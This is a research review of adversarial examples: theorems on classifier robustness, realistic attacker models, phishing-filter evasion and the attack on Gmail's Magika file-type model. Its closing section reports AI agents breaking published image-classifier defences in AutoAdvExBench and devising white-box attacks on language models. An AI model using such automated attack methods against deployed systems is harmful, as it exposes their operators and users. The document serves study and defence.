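For n = 784 and U = 1, changing 65 pixels is enough for 99% of images. But a class spread this evenly would consist of visual noise, and the guarantee weakens quickly as a class becomes more compact. If each pixel varies over only half its range within a class, the images fit in 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of the space. U is then at least 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula gives no guarantee until the attacker changes 654 of the 784 pixels.

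*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes limits of this kind, in which adversarial examples follow from the geometry of the problem alone, from limits that assume an existing error rate. The two kinds of limits also use different definitions of a successful attack. Shafahi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier gives any label other than the original class, while Mahloujifar and colleagues compare the classifier's answer with the correct label of the altered input.

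Both definitions include cases that a person would not call adversarial examples. Changing 85 pixels can turn an image of a 3 into a real 8. If the network then classifies the image as an 8, Shafahi and colleagues count the attack as a success, even though the classification is correct. If the network still classifies it as a 3, Mahloujifar and colleagues count an error, even though the attack has not changed the network's output.

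### Whether real images meet the assumptions

The pixels of a real image are not independent, and this matters for robustness. Shafahi and colleagues showed this by enlarging MNIST images, replacing each pixel with a block of identical copies. Enlarging an image to 56 × 56 pixels quadruples the number of features without adding information. They proved that the L2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier exactly doubles. The L2 size of the image also doubles, so the larger images are no easier to attack in principle.

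Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. The results for adversarially trained networks matched the theorem. CIFAR-10 images have about as many features as the 56 × 56 digits, but networks classifying them were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attribute the vulnerability more to the complexity of the images than to the number of features.

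A nearby error may also be an input that would never occur. When features are independent, any combination of their values can occur, so every step towards an error is itself a possible input. Changing a few pixels of a photograph, however, usually produces an image no camera would record. If the result looks like the original with specks on it, a person can still name what it shows, and the attack has worked. But if the result is a scribble that is neither a 3 nor an 8, it has no correct label, so the network cannot mislabel it. A classifier could refuse to label such inputs, and Shafahi and colleagues accept that their theorem would not cover it, although an attacker could then make it refuse images it should recognise.

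Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that human vision is a classifier that is very robust to small L2 changes, so no theorem can rule out such a classifier for natural images. The evidence that people are also robust to changes in a few pixels is weaker than it looks. In the 2015 study, people read most of the altered digits correctly, but JSMA had chosen the pixels to fool a network, and nobody had searched for the pixels that would most confuse a person.

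But human vision doesn't contradict either theorem. If people's judgements define the correct labels, people make no errors, so Mahloujifar and colleagues' limit does not apply to them. People also rightly change their answer when a few pixels close the top of a 4, as Shafahi and colleagues' theorem allows.

### Compact and well-separated classes

Pal and colleagues turned the inevitability argument around. If a robust classifier exists, then the data must break the assumption that classes are widely spread. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, proved this for changes to a few pixels. Suppose that a classifier's error rate is at most δ even when an attacker changes r pixels. At least one class must then have a share 1 − δ of its images inside a region with volume at most

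exp(−r²/n) / (1 − V),

where V is the fraction of all possible images to which the classifier gives that class's label. They call such a class localized.

This condition is very weak for small budgets. With n = 784 and r = 20, the exponential is 0.60, so the region could still fill most of the space. At r = 85 it is 0.0001, which is a real restriction.

Two classes could occupy the same small region, so being compact is not enough for robustness. The 2024 paper also proves that a robust classifier exists if the regions are far enough apart. In the simplest case, any two images from different classes differ in more than 2r pixels. A classifier that returns the class of the nearest possible image is then robust to r changes, since an altered image is still closer to its own class than to any other. The theorem allows for a small overlap, which raises the error rate by an equally small amount.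 It does not show how to find the regions.

Pal and colleagues built a classifier on this principle that represents each class by a set of boxes, where a box gives every pixel a range of allowed values. The L0 distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, which is easy to count. If an image is 2 pixels from a box of its own class and 12 from the nearest box of another, four changes can at worst make those distances 6 and 8, so the nearest box still has the right label. Pal and colleagues report larger certificates than earlier methods over a wide range of budgets on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Both datasets contain simple images, so the result does not show that boxes could describe the classes of ImageNet.

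Whether photographs are localized has to be measured. Several groups, surveyed in *It Is All About Data* (2023), estimate from samples how strongly a dataset concentrates and use this to judge how robust any classifier for it could be. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead estimated the volume that each class occupies in three collections of images: vegetable seeds, food and the output of image generators. They fitted a box around each class and wrote its volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of colour values, so a larger λ means a more compact class.

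| Collection | Average λ at 32 × 32 pixels | At 48 × 48 | At 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 2.27 |
| Generated images | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.70 |

With these values, Shafahi and colleagues' L2 theorem gives a probability below 0, so it guarantees nothing. If U is at least exp(λn), their few-pixel theorem gives a guarantee only when r is greater than about n√λ. For seeds at 32 × 32 that means changing 89% of the colour values, and once λ reaches 1 no budget is large enough. The estimates are rough, because each class had only a few hundred or a few thousand original images, which the researchers multiplied by flipping, cropping and filtering. But λ would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the few-pixel theorem to give a guarantee at small budgets.

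The theorems therefore do not show that robust classifiers for photographs are impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, interprets a related theorem about points on a sphere the same way, calling the theorem a warning about geometry.

Yet the networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked became easier to fool as resolution rose. For one undefended network on the seed images, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. If the extra resolution had made no difference, as with the enlarged digits, that figure would have stayed the same. The researchers measured changes spread over the whole image, so the result may not hold for attacks on a few pixels. They do not settle whether the data or the design of the networks caused the drop.

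Some newer theorems concern the networks rather than the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, whatever their width, as long as the number of layers is fixed. These networks are untrained, so poor training data cannot be the cause, although training might remove the weakness. Other work builds on Bubeck and Sellke's "law of robustness", which relates the number of parameters in a model to how gently its output can vary while it fits its training data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that their proof assumes isoperimetry, which makes the data concentrate much as independent features do. Applying the law to photographs therefore again raises the question of whether real images meet the assumption.

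## Which attackers exist in practice

JSMA assumes an attacker who starts with a given image, knows the network's weights and wants to change as few pixels as possible. A criminal trying to get a scam past a filter may not know the weights and may have no reason to keep the changes small. If few real attackers match JSMA's assumptions, robustness to JSMA matters less for security, even when researchers have measured it correctly.

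### Attackers who can submit what they like

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that papers on defences mostly studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security problem. It sorted attackers by what they can submit to the model.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that people cannot detect | None found |
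| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that has to fool both guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Any input with certain content | Spam that advertises a product |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most papers on defences assumed an attacker close to the first row, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service that such an attacker would target. People who pirate boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers often compose an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

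Attackers may also have easier options. Knocking over a stop sign is simpler than subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car, an example researchers often use to justify their work. Papernot and colleagues suggested that an attacker could make a network misread the amount on a cheque. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a bank would reverse the payment sooner if the cheque image did not match the amount, so ordinary forgery might work better.

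An attacker may only need to submit unmodified inputs until the model misclassifies one. Many defences make this easier by making the model less accurate on them. If a defence raises the error rate from 5% to 13%, an attacker needs five attempts instead of 14 for a better than even chance of an error.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defended MNIST network that nobody had broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3. When they let an attack change the background pixels by any amount, leaving the digit readable, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the image also caused an error after a median of six queries, without using the weights.

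They apply the same objection to L0 limits, which cap the number of changed features and which they consider implausible for malware. But they make an exception for an early study of spam filters, because it gave a realistic reason for its limit.

### The case for a precise test

Carlini and colleagues accept that distance limits match real threats poorly, but value them because they make robustness claims testable. They add that a model fooled by small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, although passing the test does not show that it would resist them.

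This argument works when real attackers can make all the small changes in the test as well as larger ones. A spammer, for example, can change five words or five hundred. The argument is weaker when attackers cannot change the features freely. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that the features of network traffic depend heavily on one another, which makes many of the changes chosen by gradient-based attacks infeasible.

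Whether a defence is worth having also depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose an ordinary network is 95% accurate on unaltered images and 0% accurate under attack, while a defended network scores 87% and 47%. If a share p of all images comes from attackers, the two networks are equally accurate when

95(1 − p) = 87(1 − p) + 47p

which gives p = 8/55, or about 15%. Below that share, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real models in which the break-even share is 7.1%. This calculation counts all errors equally, so it would not suit a system in which one successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

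Ian Goodfellow, who worked on both papers, disagreed with his co-authors on one point. They wrote that a classifier with errors in a larger part of the input space should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that it matters more whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces only one altered version of each image for a given budget, but that version fools most undefended networks.

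### What companies see

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of how criminals evade machine learning. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

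*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial phishing detector that compares a page's appearance with the websites of known brands. If the page closely resembles a brand's website but is not the real one, the detector treats it as phishing. If the resemblance is weak, it lets the page through. Human analysts review uncertain cases, and users may see those pages in the meantime.

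Apruzzese and colleagues studied a phishing detector that, in July 2022, placed about 9,000 phishing pages in its uncertain range. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lists blurry logos and background patterns among these tricks, and neither of the two requires access to the model.

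A phishing page also has to fool its visitors. Yuan and colleagues showed a mixture of real and fake pages to 470 people, who knew that the study was about phishing. Participants recognised the pages that had evaded the commercial detector more easily than ordinary phishing pages. On pages that the researchers altered themselves, people noticed added typos but tended to overlook a new background, which is a much larger visual change. A limit on changed pixels would therefore be a poor model of the changes a phisher can make without visitors noticing. Draganovic and colleagues tested 126 people who did not know that the study was about phishing, and the best-made pages deceived most of them, including IT experts.

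Attackers usually face more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system delays its response, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change affected the result.

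The third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, and a query count does not include the time they spent.

Few researchers measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. They recommend that researchers

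- model threats to the whole system instead of one network,
- include human work in the cost of an attack,
- work with companies, and
- publish their code.

Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, want every defence to withstand an attacker who knows how it works. A company deciding what to fix first can reasonably follow Apruzzese and colleagues, but a claim that no adversarial examples exist has to meet the stricter standard.

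### Documented evasion

Real attackers regularly get past filters. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) studied ten months of messages that had passed every security layer at five companies and been reported by employees. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems in interviews with people who build them. Neither study shows that the attackers had a model's weights.

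*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed alleged real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public list of attacks on AI systems. In some well-known cases, academics had attacked real products without malice. These cases prove that an attack is possible, but not that anyone would profit from it.

The evidence that criminals do not use gradients is still incomplete. Incident databases contain only what someone noticed and reported, and a page designed with gradients might look like any other odd page. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded only that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security incidents. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners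 and found that all six threat models it examined applied to some real systems, but that researchers often assume more access than attackers usually have.

### One filter under three kinds of access

Gmail's attachment filter shows how much the attacker's access matters. Gmail sends attachments to scanners that specialise in different file types. To help choose the scanner, it used Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes. If Magika gets the type wrong, a harmful file may go to a scanner that cannot recognise it.

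In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured how many bytes an attacker would have to change.

| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's weights, free to change any byte | 5 | 90% |
| Gmail's weights, keeping the file usable | 13 | 90% |
| One substitute, trained from a different random start | 10 | 35% |
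| 512 substitutes, against a new defence | 50 | 20% |

Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail was using, so a white-box attacker could calculate its derivatives. The first two rows measure the danger from such an attacker. With Gmail's permission, Nasr and colleagues also sent a malicious PDF to their own account, though they had to get past other checks too. The number of bytes changed is useful for comparing defences, but a real attacker could change more.

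An attacker can also gain this access when a filter runs on the user's own computer, as part of Google's phishing protection does in Chrome. Draganovic and colleagues note that researchers cracked Google's page filter in 2016. Google later added an image-recognition network, and *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) tested whether attackers could evade the new version.

**Grey-box.** If Google had published one set of weights and used another, an attacker could still have trained substitutes with the public code. Nasr and colleagues call this attacker black-box, but in Biggio and Roli's scheme it is grey-box. Attacks from one substitute transferred 35% of the time, and training more substitutes brought the success rate close to the white-box rate. A low transfer rate from a single substitute is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker with plenty of computing power.

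The new defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail, scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network processes them. The key is harder to replace than a password, because the network has to be retrained on bytes scrambled with the new key. An attacker who obtained both the key and the weights could still succeed.

A black-box attacker, who has no substitute model, would have to test files on the live service. Nasr and colleagues report that attacking the defended model directly succeeds more often than transferring attacks to it, so the 20% in the table is not an upper bound for this attacker. A defender would need to know how many queries a success takes and how many the service allows before it reacts. A success can take few queries, as with the 320 in the phishing contest, and Facebook's early layers exist to keep the number allowed low.

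### Open weights and AI agents

More attackers can now meet the assumptions behind white-box attacks. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run JSMA or a stronger attack on it without querying it. The Gmail case shows that releasing a model can also expose a private model that resembles it. But that release also let outside researchers find the weakness and help fix it.

AI agents are reducing the expertise that an adaptive attack requires. *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests agents on published defences for image classifiers, narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that proposed distinct defences and came with code. Most of that code would not run even after a few hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 from a self-study course that are deliberately easy to analyse.

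For each defence, an agent receives the code, 1,000 images and an L∞ budget. It succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images. The table combines results from March and July 2025.

| Agent | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

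Many of the agents' failures had little to do with how robust the defences were. Of the 51 research defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in a standard form and obtained gradients for 22, then broke 11. In the March tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts cost only about $0.51 per defence. At a success rate of 13% on research defences, that comes to about $4 for each one it broke. The benchmark does not measure attacks that change only a few pixels. A defence that an agent failed to break may still be weak; for example, a network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% counts as unbroken.

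Agents have improved since then, so these scores probably understate what they can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes automated attacks of this kind as the minimum test for new defences. Criminals could use the same tools on any model with open weights, but blurring a logo is still easier for a phisher, as long as it gets past filters.
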